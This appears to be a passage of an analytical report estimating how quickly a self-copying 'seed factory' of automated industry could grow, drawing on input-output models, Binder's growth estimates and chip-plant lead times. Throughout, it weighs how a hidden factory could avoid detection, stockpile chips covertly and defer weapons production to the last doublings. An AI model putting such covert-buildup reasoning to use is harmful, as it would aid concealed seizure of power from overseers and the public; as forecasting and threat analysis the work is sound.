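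A small factory also leaves its specialised machines mostly idle. It may need a bearing grinder for only a few hours a month, but it still has to own and copy one. Modern industry avoids this waste because thousands of specialised suppliers each serve many customers. Simplified designs need fewer such machines, but they tend to be heavier or less efficient, which slows copying. A seed of 10,000 tonnes might therefore double faster than one of 100 tonnes, even though its individual machines are slower.

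No small site is known to have achieved full closure. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, took in raw materials and made its own iron, steel, glass, tyres and engines. But it covered 1,100 acres, relied on distant mines and forests, and achieved near-complete closure only for cars, which are much simpler to make than everything in a car factory. Only a large industrial economy is known to make all its own machinery. Metzger and colleagues think a lunar industry should work the same way, as a network of specialised sites, and avoid the word "self-replicator" for that reason.

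On this evidence, a one-tonne seed is credible only if it relies on many purchased parts or on technology that does not yet exist. A hundred tonnes is optimistic for a factory that starts from ore, because the figure comes from unproven designs. An analyst might use 10,000 tonnes as a more cautious figure, though no detailed design supports it and the true minimum could be higher.

### What a larger seed costs and saves

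Starting with a factory of 10,000 tonnes instead of 100 removes 6.6 doublings, or more than six and a half years if each takes a year. This mainly saves time, since the skipped years are the ones when the factory is smallest and easiest to hide. The larger factory is also harder to set up in secret. A hundred tonnes of equipment fits on four 25-tonne lorries, while 10,000 tonnes needs 400 lorries and a site large enough to receive them.

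A larger seed may still need less mass from outside overall, because it has room for machines that a smaller one would leave out. Suppose a 100-tonne seed has 96% closure and a 10,000-tonne seed has 99%. To reach a million tonnes, the small seed needs about 40,100 tonnes from outside, counting the seed itself, and the large one needs 19,900. To reach 50,000 tonnes, the small seed needs 2,100 tonnes and the large one 10,400. The two totals are equal at a final mass of about 330,000 tonnes.

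The two seeds also receive their outside supply at different times. Half of the large seed's supply is the seed itself, which arrives before any unusual growth needs explaining and could pass for ordinary steelworks equipment. The small seed gets half of its supply during the last doubling, when its orders are largest and most likely to expose the buyer. A state could avoid much of the early buying by moving machines out of its own plants.

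## Estimating the doubling time from how fast today's factories could reproduce themselves

The examples so far have mostly assumed that a factory doubles in a year. Existing industry offers a way to check this. An analyst can take the machines and buildings that a country's factories already use, and ask how long those factories would need to produce the same amount again. This is their self-production time, and the quickest estimate of it is

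self-production time = value of capital stock / value added per year,

where value added is what the factories' output sells for, minus what they paid for materials and services.

Davidson and Hadshar, in their note for Forethought, apply this to American manufacturing with figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles the US national accounts. In 2022 manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so their self-production time was 2.1 years. (The note prints "bn" for both figures and writes the ratio upside down, but neither slip affects the answer.)

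The note treats these two years as a doubling time, but the stock would double sooner because new machines can start making machines before the two years are up. With this compounding, the stock grows at 2.6/5.4 = 0.48 per year and doubles in 1.4 years. But some of the output has to replace worn-out equipment. If a tenth of the stock wears out each year, the growth rate falls to 0.38 and the doubling time rises to 1.8 years. The two corrections nearly cancel, so "about two years" is still a fair estimate.

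Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the figure to about a year or less. Factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens the estimate a little. The ratio also excludes human labour, which makes up about half the cost of producing capital, but they expect round-the-clock operation to more than offset the cost of robots. The largest adjustment is for better management, because they think very capable AI directing the work could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four.

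That factor accounts for nearly all of the drop from two years to one, and it is the least certain part of the estimate. According to the note, the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average, and top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. But when labour is cheap, growth depends on output per machine, and a more skilful operator adds little to a lathe that already runs all day at its proper speed.

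### What a robot could earn

Their other estimate starts from the value of a robot's work. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as well as the average person, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar consider this too fast, because a robot's price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. The manufacturer might spread that cost over ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, the price of each year's robots would have to cover a whole new factory, so this part of their cost would rise tenfold. Building factories in weeks would also be very expensive, if it is possible at all. These corrections give a doubling time of one to two years. The note then halves that figure, assuming AI could take over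 the human planning and design work included in a robot's price, which brings it back to about a year.

They give this method less weight than the capital ratio. In the main text, they expect robots to double in about a year at first, but the appendix ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades". Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years during their booms, and the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

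Binder similarly calculates that a $30,000 robot earning a wage of $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. This payback time isn't a doubling time either, because a robot can earn a human wage only while labour is scarce and there are machines for it to operate. In a workshop with a hundred lathes, the thousandth robot would earn almost nothing until somebody built more lathes.

### The balanced growth calculation

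A single ratio for manufacturing leaves out much of the supply chain. Factories buy ore, electricity and transport from industries that have their own equipment, and those industries would have to grow too. Most factories also make things like food, medicines and cars, which don't help build another factory.

Input-output tables deal with both problems. They record how much each industry buys from every other, such as how much electricity and ore go into aluminium and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points.

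A simple example is an economy that has only steelworks and machine shops. Each tonne of new machines requires 1.25 tonnes of steel, some of which becomes scrap. Making one tonne of steel a year takes 0.4 tonnes of machinery, and making one tonne of machines a year takes 1.5 tonnes. A tenth of all machinery wears out each year. The economy starts with 200 tonnes of machinery, 50 in the steelworks and 150 in the shops.

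1. The steelworks make 50/0.4 = 125 tonnes of steel a year.
2. The shops make 150/1.5 = 100 tonnes of machines a year, which uses all 125 tonnes of steel.
3. Twenty tonnes of the new machines replace worn-out ones, leaving 80 tonnes for growth.
4. The growth rate is 80/200 = 0.40 per year, so the doubling time is 0.69/0.40 = 1.7 years.

As long as a quarter of the machinery stays in the steelworks, the two industries grow together and no steel goes to waste. The same answer comes from algebra. If s and m are the yearly outputs of steel and machines, and g is the growth rate, then

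s = 1.25m

m = (0.1 + g) × (0.4s + 1.5m).

Putting the first line into the second gives 1 = (0.1 + g) × 2, so g = 0.40.

With hundreds of industries the equation becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx,

where x lists each industry's yearly output. Ax is what the industries use up, Dx is what they need to replace worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment they need in order to grow. The solution in which every industry grows at the same rate gives the maximum balanced growth rate. It is also called the von Neumann growth rate, after the same mathematician who studied self-copying machines.

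An economy with the wrong mix of industries grows more slowly at first. If the 200 tonnes were split equally, the shops could make only 67 tonnes of machines a year, much of the steelworks would stand idle, and the growth rate would be 0.23. A planner could reach the right mix in a little over a year and a half by sending every new machine to the shops.

### Applying it to the United States

In the 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder solves this equation for the American economy, assuming that robots and AI have replaced all workers but technology is otherwise unchanged. The main data are the BEA's 2017 tables for 398 industries and its figures for the equipment and buildings each industry owns. Private plant and equipment comes to about $27 trillion. (Davidson and Hadshar's $5.4 trillion for manufacturing is a fifth of that, which is at least plausible.) Binder adds about $7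 trillion of roads, water systems and public power stations, because private industry could not run without them.

The estimated doubling time depends heavily on how many hours the equipment runs. In the two-industry example, doubling everyone's hours would halve the machinery needed for a given output and, provided that machines wore out no faster, raise the growth rate from 0.40 to 0.90. Binder uses Census Bureau surveys of how much factories produce now and how much they could produce if they had to.

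| How intensively plants run | Growth rate per year, free labour | With the cost of robots and computers |
|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| At full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Round the clock, as in a wartime emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Every hour of the week, with no stops | 1.38 | 1.26 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between the last two rows. Robots could do maintenance faster than human crews, but furnaces would still need to cool and cutting tools would still wear out. Running equipment for longer hours would wear it out faster, but the effect is small. If all equipment wore out in proportion to its output, the emergency figure for free labour would fall from 0.85 to about 0.83.

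The rate of 0.79 means a doubling time of about ten and a half months. Binder then makes further deductions.

| Included in the estimate, at emergency hours | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Twice as much capital for mining and fuel | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 1.2 |
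| A share of output for consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 |

Replacing workers with robots and computers slows growth surprisingly little. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body does the work of about four full-time people, and that a $425,000 share of a data centre can do the thinking for about 130. The computing figure is very uncertain because it relies on an estimate of the human brain's processing power, and plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46. Binder does not publish a rate for costs a hundred times higher, though the uncertainty about the brain would allow computing costs that high.

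Metals also matter little, because iron is plentiful and poorer copper ores would slow growth only slightly. Energy is a bigger problem, since building several times today's capital stock would use up most of the oil. Without allowing for construction delays, an economy that ran entirely on solar panels with four hours of battery storage would grow at 0.45 per year, and one that ran on nuclear power at 0.50. Those rates mean doubling times of about a year and a half. They may be the better guide for a hidden factory, because it would be difficult to bring in fuel unnoticed, although a solar-powered steelworks would need more than four hours of storage to run through the night.

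Binder also repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, with coarser data. Without Britain and Ireland, whose figures are unreliable, the results range from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France and average 0.54. So the American figure is not a fluke, although the check leaves out China, the world's largest manufacturer.

A real economy could not start out growing this fast, because it has the wrong mix of industries. At maximum growth, machinery would make up 17% of American output, compared with 1% now. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift to the right mix and finds that energy production, the best single measure of the economy's size, would take about four years to double the first time and about half as long the second. A state that converted its existing industry would go through this slow start, which a purpose-built seed could avoid by having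 the right mix from the beginning.

### Redesigning production around cheap robots

All of these rates assume that factories keep working as they did in 2017, which would make little sense in an economy with hardly any human workers. Growth is considerably faster if production methods can change, as Binder argues. The central estimate is then a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. This still requires no new inventions beyond the robots and AI.

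The safest saving is to stop building things that only people need, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. If robots also build factories about as fast as anyone has so far, the rate rises from 0.68 to 0.88.

Another saving comes from lighter equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years makes sense when the economy grows by 3% a year. In an economy that doubles annually, total output would grow a billionfold over the machine's life, so its own output after the first few years would hardly matter. Lighter, shorter-lived machines could add almost 0.17 to the rate if engineers took the idea to its limit. The limits for each type of equipment are rough guesses by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and no measurements support them.

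Robots could also work with less machinery each. A steel mill from 1947 might need fifty workers where a modern one needs five, but it uses less equipment per tonne of steel, which is a worthwhile trade when robots are cheap. The maximum growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947 because companies kept adding machinery to save labour. Binder tests this by making production methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 available in the model for the 97 industries whose products are similar enough to compare.

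Better management adds less than Davidson and Hadshar suppose. Binder starts from data showing that a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity gets about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Only about a third of the spread between plants seems to come from things AI could fix, so the typical plant might improve by 10 to 15%. Half of that improvement goes into saving labour, which is already cheap.

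| Production methods, with emergency hours and fast construction | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods unchanged | 0.68 | 12 |
| Without anything that only people need | 0.88 | 9 |
| Also better management, lighter equipment and more robots per machine | 1.28 | 6.5 |
| Old and new methods mixed, using only the most reliable comparisons and nothing that only people need | 1.12 | 7 |
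| All comparable industries mixed, with better management and lighter equipment | 1.7–1.8 | 4.5–5 |

The 1.12 figure is the most trustworthy of those above 1 because it compares goods in physical units, such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours. The estimates near 2 combine several uncertain gains, and using them also requires assuming that robots could do every manual job in a 1947 factory. Binder also has not recalculated how scarcer ores and fuel would affect these new methods.

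### Making everything five times smaller

A machine shop also seems to take about a year to copy itself. In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, the Autofac's designer subtracted the cost of the steel from the price of a small shop's tools and counted the rest as a machinist's pay. This came to roughly a year of work, and a professional machinist agreed with the figure. Making everything a fifth of the size accounts for the largest part of the reduction from a year to the Autofac's five weeks.

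The argument about size works well for cutting metal. Small machine tools have less distance to move, so a tonne of them can shape five times as much metal per hour as a tonne of full-sized ones.

It would also need about five times as much power. The 50 kg Autofac draws 3 kilowatts, or 60 kilowatts per tonne, far more than the one to ten kilowatts used earlier to compare a seed with world electricity use. Anyone building a billion Autofacs would also have to build power stations for them, and there is no advantage in making wind turbines small.

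The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains how energy sources limit growth. A source's payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as went into building it. An economy that runs on that source has a growth rate of at most one divided by the payback time. For today's energy sources the payback time is around a year, which limits the growth rate to about 1 per year and the doubling time to at least eight months. Autofacs that had to build their own power supply with existing technology could not double every five weeks, however fast their lathes ran. Binder thinks very thin, short-lived solar panels could cut the payback time to about ten days, but nobody yet makes them on a large scale.

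Some work does not speed up at small scale. The designer mentions the heat-treating oven, and also electric motors, which have to be larger in proportion to the machine. If a fifth of the year's work ran at its old speed, copying an Autofac would take more than nine weeks.

A steel mill doesn't shrink well either. If the machine shops in the two-industry economy became five times faster while the steelworks stayed the same, the economy's growth rate would less than triple, from 0.40 to 1.15, and its doubling time would fall from 21 months to seven. The Autofac's five weeks is best read as the speed of a machine shop that other people supply with steel, electronics and power.

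### Can dollars measure machines?

Input-output tables measure steel and machines in dollars rather than physical quantities, but this affects the balanced growth calculation less than one might expect. If the price of steel doubled in the two-industry example, the machine shops would have to spend twice as much on steel, but each dollar's worth of steel would take half as much machinery to make. These changes cancel, so the growth rate would stay at 0.40. Prices do cause errors where an industry sells many different products, because the tables treat a dollar spent on a lathe and a dollar spent on a lawnmower as if they bought the same thing. Grouping the American economy into 45 industries instead of 398 lowers Binder's figure from 0.61 to 0.54.

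A more serious weakness is that the BEA counts old equipment at its depreciated value, whereas a factory that copies itself has to build new equipment at full cost. If replacing manufacturers' equipment cost twice its book value, the self-production time from the simple ratio would be about four years instead of two. Binder's calculation also uses depreciated values, so it may overestimate how fast factories could reproduce themselves, although machines that last longer than the accounts assume would also need replacing less often.

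### Full automation and consumption

Most economic forecasts for AI are far lower than Binder's. In a model by the research organisation RAND, AI agents make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. Added to ordinary growth of 3%, that would double the economy about every ten years. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that growth far above 3% is doubtful because rich countries struggle to sustain even that rate.

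The main difference is whether machines can do all the work. Today's economy gains little from building more factories than it has workers to run, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace old equipment. Trammell and Korinek find that growth would be dramatically faster if machines could do all the work of making more machines. If automation is only partial, the tasks people still do limit growth. Jones and Tonetti calculate that American businesses would have missed 87% of their productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 if they had automated no new tasks in that time.

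Binder replies that even if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is a reasonable answer for a whole country but a much weaker one for a secret factory, which can't recruit millions of workers from elsewhere and would have to bring more people to the site with every doubling.

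None of this shows that full automation will happen. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the EA Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. For the seed factory argument, the doubling time estimate mostly needs to show that such an explosion is possible, because the argument already assumes that somebody has a factory that can run without people.

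Consumption would also slow a secret factory's growth less than a country's. A national economy that reinvested half of its output would double every 20 months, but a hidden site has no population to support and could reinvest nearly all of its output. Weapons don't add to productive capacity, so a factory that spent half its surplus on them would grow half as fast. Its owner would do better to put off making weapons until the last few doublings.

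### Would a small seed grow as fast as an economy?

Binder describes the calculated rate as the maximum for any economy that uses the same production methods, even one built from scratch. A small seed using those methods would probably grow much more slowly.

Suppose the smallest workable steelworks weighs 150 tonnes instead of 50. With 150 tonnes of machine shops, the two-industry economy then needs 300 tonnes of machinery to make the same 100 tonnes of machines a year. Thirty tonnes replace worn-out equipment and 70 are left for growth, so the growth rate drops from 0.40 to 0.23 and the doubling time rises from 1.7 years to three. The steelworks would not run at full capacity until the shops had tripled. A real seed would have the same problem with its chemical plants, bearing grinders and, above all, its chip-making equipment.

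A factory that buys its materials can double faster. If the example economy bought all of its steel, it would need only machine shops, and its growth rate would rise to 1/1.5 − 0.1 = 0.57 per year, for a doubling time of 1.2 years. The steelworks that supply it would still have to grow, but the calculation would leave them out. A very short doubling time for a small factory may therefore indicate poor closure.

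Using a one-year doubling time for a 10,000-tonne seed with high closure means assuming that the seed works as efficiently as an economy with 398 industries. Two or three years seems more cautious for the early doublings, though nobody has data from a real seed factory to test that estimate.

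## Allowing for the slowest sector: chip plants and other long builds

A robot body is no use without a computer to control it. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a post by an engineer at a Samsung chip plant in the United States, quotes a growth rate of 14% a year for the world's most advanced chips. If a factory's chip supply grew at that rate while its capacity to make robot bodies doubled every year, after five years it could make 32 times as many bodies as at the start but would have chips for only 1.9 times as many. Output of working robots would grow by 14% a year, and everything that depends on robots would soon slow to the same pace.

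A slow input such as chips sets the pace of growth only when the factory can't use a different kind, draw on a stockpile or buy more from outside. A factory that begins with 1% of the world's chips and doubles every year can keep buying for about eight doublings before it needs all of them, assuming world output keeps growing at 14% a year. A stockpile runs out sooner. To double three times without any new chips, the factory needs a reserve seven times as large as the number already in use.

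### What a delay does to growth

The lag, τ, is the delay between committing materials to a new plant and the plant's first output. Let a be the yearly output of new machines per unit of capital, after replacing worn-out ones. The machines that start work today were paid for by the smaller stock K that existed τ years ago, so the stock grows at

dK/dt = a × K(t − τ).

If growth is steady at rate g, the stock of τ years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−gτ). This gives

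g = a × e^(−gτ).

Since g appears on both sides, the easiest way to solve the equation is to try values until the two sides agree. With a = 1 and τ = 0.5, a guess of g = 0.70 makes the right-hand side e^(−0.35), which is also 0.70.

| Output per unit of capital, a (per year) | Lag, τ (years) | Growth rate, g (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 8 months |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 12 months |
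| 1 | 3 | 0.35 | 24 months |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 25 days |
| 10 | 3 | 0.83 | 10 months |

Machines that are ten times as productive make the stock grow ten times as fast if there is no lag, but only 2.4 times as fast with a three-year lag. The machines finished today were started by the stock of three years ago, and faster growth makes that stock a smaller fraction of today's. At g = 0.83, it was only a twelfth.

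Once machines are very productive, shortening the lag raises the growth rate more than making the machines even more productive. In the last row of the table, g is 0.83. Another tenfold rise in productivity would lift it to 1.42, while cutting the lag from three years to one instead would lift it to 1.75.

The equation treats the whole economy as a single industry, but its result is close to that of a much more detailed calculation. When *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives every building and machine a lag of half a year, the maximum growth rate of the American economy falls from 0.79 to 0.58. Putting a = 0.79 and τ = 0.5 into the equation gives 0.59.

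The lag is usually shorter than the construction time, because builders don't commit all the materials on the first day. Binder takes the effective lag as about half the construction time. A three-year project would then have a lag of 18 months, which gives a doubling time of 17 months when a = 1. Halving slightly understates the lag when growth is very fast, because the materials that wait longest account for the most lost growth.

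### Building a chip plant

Tesla built its car factory in Shanghai in 168 days. A plant for advanced chips takes two to four years to build and costs $10 billion to $25 billion, according to a post by a Samsung engineer.

1. Crews put up the building. Concrete alone needs about a month to reach full strength.
2. They fit out the clean rooms, where a cubic foot of air may contain at most 10 or 100 particles of half a micron or larger, depending on the standard.
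3. Suppliers deliver hundreds or thousands of specialised machines, which make up most of the plant's cost. Some of these take 12 to 18 months to arrive after the order.
4. Engineers install and test the machines. Some faults appear only after weeks or months of running.
5. The plant makes trial wafers, the thin discs of silicon that carry the chips, and engineers work to raise the yield, which is the share of chips that work. At the leading edge this has historically taken one to two years.
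6. In normal production, a wafer still spends months in the plant before its chips are ready for packaging.

Raising the yield is the hardest step to speed up by thinking faster. A wafer goes through thousands of operations, and a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350. AI could find the cause sooner, but engineers would still have to run more wafers to test the correction. Binder uses 90 days for an advanced wafer's time in production, which allows only about four full trials a year if each starts after the last one ends. Engineers could learn more from each round by running many different trials side by side, but some faults appear only at high production volume.

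If the time for yield learning is added to construction time, an advanced plant takes three to six years from groundbreaking to reliable output. Its effective lag is shorter, because spending is spread over the construction period and the plant produces some good chips while engineers are still improving the yield. The table's three years seems reasonable for today's industry, though perhaps a little high.

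The scarcest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each costs about $300 million and weighs 180 tonnes, more than NASA's 100-tonne seed factory. Saville (2026), in *Counting Atoms*, puts production at 48 a year. The Samsung engineer gives about 65 a year in one place and 65 a quarter in another, but the quarterly figure is probably a mistake.

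Saville estimates that doubling the output of EUV machines would take five to seven years, because the German firm Zeiss polishes their mirrors to atomic flatness by a process that can't go any faster. This reason doesn't fully support the estimate. Slow polishing delays each mirror, but Zeiss could finish twice as many in the same time with twice as many polishing lines. The doubling time depends mainly on how long it takes to build those lines and find people, or robots, able to run them.

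Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* says chip production probably has the longest lag of any process by which AI could speed up its own progress. No country has the whole supply chain for advanced chips, and the paper lists the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands among the countries involved. A state that wanted to make advanced chips in secret would have to reproduce equipment and skills that are now spread across several countries.

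Chips were also scarce in 2026. In *The Chip Insider*, the research firm TechInsights attributes the shortage and steep price rises partly to AI demand and partly to deeper changes in the industry. The chip market was growing by only 11% a year in constant dollars, and growth in chipmaking equipment was low. New equipment adds to chip supply only after a delay, so slow equipment growth meant the industry was not yet preparing to double every year.

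### Would chips prevent annual doubling?

In response to the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one commenter expected advanced chips to be the main obstacle to doubling the world's machinery every year with current technology, but probably not one that would prevent fairly fast growth. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chipmaking is a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about its cost, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by investing more in chip production.

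In an economy that doubles every year, a chip plant that takes three years to build will open when the economy is eight times as large as it was when construction began. To keep up, the economy must have seven plants' worth of capacity under construction for every plant running. This makes chip capacity effectively eight times as expensive. But something that makes up 1% of all capital can become eight times as expensive without slowing the rest of the economy much.

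If s is the share of capital with a three-year lag, and everything else has no lag, an economy that would otherwise double in a year grows at the rate that solves

g × (1 − s + s × e^(3g)) = 0.69.

| Share of capital with a three-year lag | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| 1% | 13 |
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 16 |
| All | 29 |

In Binder's fastest-growing economy, all electronics make up 6.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Chip plants are only part of the electronics industry, so their share of capital is probably a few per cent at most. On these numbers, chips would add a few months to a one-year doubling time.

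When Binder's later work gives each industry its own lag, with extra time to bring chip plants into service, the growth rate falls only from 0.79 to 0.68. That calculation assumes construction matches the fastest projects on record and commissioning takes about a third of the usual time. The second assumption is more doubtful for chips, because robots and AI would have to get through yield learning much faster than anyone has so far.

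These results describe an economy that already has the right number of plants under construction, which today's industry does not. A plant begun now adds nothing for the first few years, however much its owner spends. Binder makes this distinction in the same reply, and the argument that chips are a small share of capital applies to an economy already arranged for fast growth. Binder also doubts that chips would slow the transition from today's economy, but had not studied this in detail and acknowledged that the model might miss the problem because it groups chips with other products.

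The commenter doubted that extra spending could expand such a complicated industry quickly enough, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck at about the fourth doubling instead of the first. That seems likely, because robots need only a small share of world chip production at first and robot makers can outbid makers of phones and cars, but after several doublings there are no other customers left to outbid.

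Early investment also requires someone to trust the forecast. Chip plants need EUV machines, and ASML's suppliers need new workshops before more of those machines can be built. If these two stages took three years each, the suppliers would have to start building for a market 64 times the present size. Few private firms would take that risk. A government or AI running the whole programme would have less trouble, because it would be planning for its own demand.

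The Samsung engineer is far more pessimistic. The post concludes that even if AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed and capable humanoid robots were available, chip production would grow only 20 to 30% faster over the next two to three years than it otherwise would. For advanced chips, growth would rise from 14% to about 17 or 18% a year, shortening the doubling time from 5.3 years to a little over four. Robots would add little because modern chip plants are already automated apart from maintenance and repairs.

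The engineer calls the forecast a guess, but has more than three years' experience of deploying AI in chip plants. The forecast also conflicts with Binder's result less than it appears to. Most plants that open within three years are already under construction, so even a huge increase in investment could hardly change output over that period. The conflict would come in the following decade. The engineer's test is whether ASML could go from making about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. If it could, that would suggest the obstacles are mostly organisational.

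*Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth* observes that the chip industry outgrew the world economy for decades without causing explosive growth. This doesn't settle the argument, because people still had to do most of the work in other industries, so cheaper and more plentiful chips could not make everything else grow as fast.

### Older chips, stockpiles and smaller computers

A seed factory might not need the newest chips. Motor controllers, furnaces and power converters can use older designs, which plants can make without EUV machines. Engineers have already solved most of the yield problems for these designs, so copying an old plant should take less time than opening a leading-edge one.

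But older chips need more silicon and electricity for each calculation. In Binder's model, a server with eight advanced chips draws about 12 kilowatts and supplies the computing for the work of 130 people, or roughly 90 watts per person. A robot that replaces four workers therefore needs less than 0.4 kilowatts for computing. If older chips used ten times as much power, the robot would need 3.7 kilowatts for computing, nearly four times what its body draws. The factory would still work, but it would need a larger power supply and give off more heat.

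Computing needs may also be far higher than Binder's central estimate, which works out at about $3,300 worth of data centre for each worker replaced. Binder writes in *AI Frontiers* that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly, but the rates in the underlying series imply a doubling time of 18 months instead of 10.5. At a thousand times the cost, replacing each worker would take $3.3 million of computing, which would need 47 years to pay for itself at a salary of $70,000 a year. Binder agrees that costs this high would slow growth considerably but expects them to fall quickly.

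If the central estimate is right, a small factory needs few advanced chips. A site with 1,000 robots, each doing the work of four people, would need 31 servers, or about 250 chips. If this site weighs 10,000 tonnes and its chip needs grow in proportion to its mass, it would need about 250,000 chips at ten million tonnes and more than 300 million at 13 billion tonnes. A government could probably stockpile enough for the early doublings, if it could buy them without revealing their purpose. For the later doublings, it would need its own chip industry or control of everyone else's.

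A stockpile can also cover the time it takes to build that industry. A factory that doubles every year and starts building its first chip plants immediately needs three years' supply of chips, which is the sevenfold reserve described earlier. When the plants open, they must be large enough to supply a factory eight times the original size. If the owner waits until the stockpile is nearly empty to start building, growth stops for about three years.

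The minimum size of a chip plant remains a problem. A single EUV machine would make up nearly 2% of the weight of a 10,000-tonne seed, and the plant would need hundreds of other machines. The EUV machine would also stand idle most of the time in a factory that needs only a few hundred chips a year. An owner would do better to buy or stockpile chips early on and build plants later, although the seed would then start with lower closure.

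### Turbines, castings and machine tools

The wait for other equipment can be even longer than for a chip plant. Saville reports a seven-year backlog for gas turbines, which might fall to four or five years at best. The backlog exists because customers have ordered many more turbines than the makers can produce. Each turbine blade is a single crystal of nickel alloy that takes only 48 to 72 hours to solidify, and a foundry with more furnaces could cast more blades in that time.

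Binder therefore leaves queues out of the lag calculation and counts only the time it takes to make each item. A large power transformer takes about three months to make, although buyers may wait years for one, and a ship's hull takes about 12 months. A casting twice as thick takes about four times as long to solidify, but even large castings usually cool in days or weeks. An owner that can build its own foundries and transformer works could avoid most of the queue. A secret programme buying turbines today would have to wait with everyone else or pay to move ahead.

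Standard machine tools take weeks to deliver, and specialised ones can take more than a year. Saville is more worried about a shortage of machinists to run them. The United States has 354,800 machinists, 30% of whom are over 55, and training enough new ones for even basic relief would take three to five years. The shortage would limit an ordinary industrial expansion, but capable robots in a seed factory would have to learn the skill only once, because the software could then be copied.

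Machine tools also have a short payback time, a measure that Binder extends from energy sources to every sector. For steelworks, the payback time is how long they must run to make all the steel that goes into building an equal set of steelworks, including the steel that other suppliers use along the way. The estimates below assume that robots and AI have replaced workers and that plants run emergency hours.

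| Sector | Payback with today's energy (days) | Payback if everything runs on solar electricity (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 | 4 |
| Electric power | 30 | 572 |
| Machine tools | 29 | 29 |
| Machine shops | 19 | 19 |
| Iron and steel | 18 | 19 |
| Material-handling equipment | 17 | 17 |
| Computing | 10 | 10 |

With today's energy, the longest payback time is 41 days, which limits growth to 9 per year. The whole economy grows much more slowly, at 1.15 per year by Binder's calculation, because each sector has to supply all the others as well as itself. With solar electricity, the limit falls to 0.64 and the whole economy grows at 0.48, so power generation is the slowest sector. Power looks much faster in the first column because factories now get much of their energy by burning fuel directly.

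Chips could be a bottleneck even though computing has the shortest payback in the table with today's energy. That payback is the time data centres must run to do the computing needed to build more data centres, and it doesn't include the time a chip plant takes to open. Chipmaking is heavy on equipment by another of Binder's measures. Chip plants must run for about 235 days before they have used as much electricity as went into building them, compared with 38 days for aluminium.

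Payback time is also counted only from when the equipment starts running, so it leaves out the wait before that. In the lag equation, a ten-day payback corresponds to an a of about 36 per year. Without a lag, equipment that productive could double every week. With a three-year lag, doubling would take just over seven months, and shortening the payback from ten days to one would reduce that only to a little under five months.

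## Turning doublings into dates, tonnes and megawatts

Four doubling times cover most of the plausible range for a seed factory. Two years is a cautious figure for a small factory. One year is close to the result in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* for a fully automated economy. Six months would require production methods redesigned around cheap robots, and five weeks is the Autofac designer's estimate for a machine shop with outside suppliers. The table shows how many years a factory of each size would need to reach 13 Gt, roughly the mass of the world's machinery.

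| Size now | Doublings left | Doubling every 2 years | Every year | Every 6 months | Every 5 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne | 33.6 | 67 | 34 | 17 | 3.2 |
| 100 tonnes | 27.0 | 54 | 27 | 13 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 tonnes | 23.6 | 47 | 24 | 12 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 tonnes | 20.3 | 41 | 20 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 100,000 tonnes | 17.0 | 34 | 17 | 8.5 | 1.6 |
| 1 million tonnes | 13.7 | 27 | 14 | 6.8 | 1.3 |
| 13 million tonnes | 10.0 | 20 | 10 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
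| 1 Gt | 3.7 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 0.4 |

The time to grow from one size to another is the difference between the doubling counts in their rows, multiplied by the doubling time. Growing from 10,000 tonnes to a million takes 20.3 − 13.7 = 6.6 doublings, or 6.6 years if the factory doubles annually.

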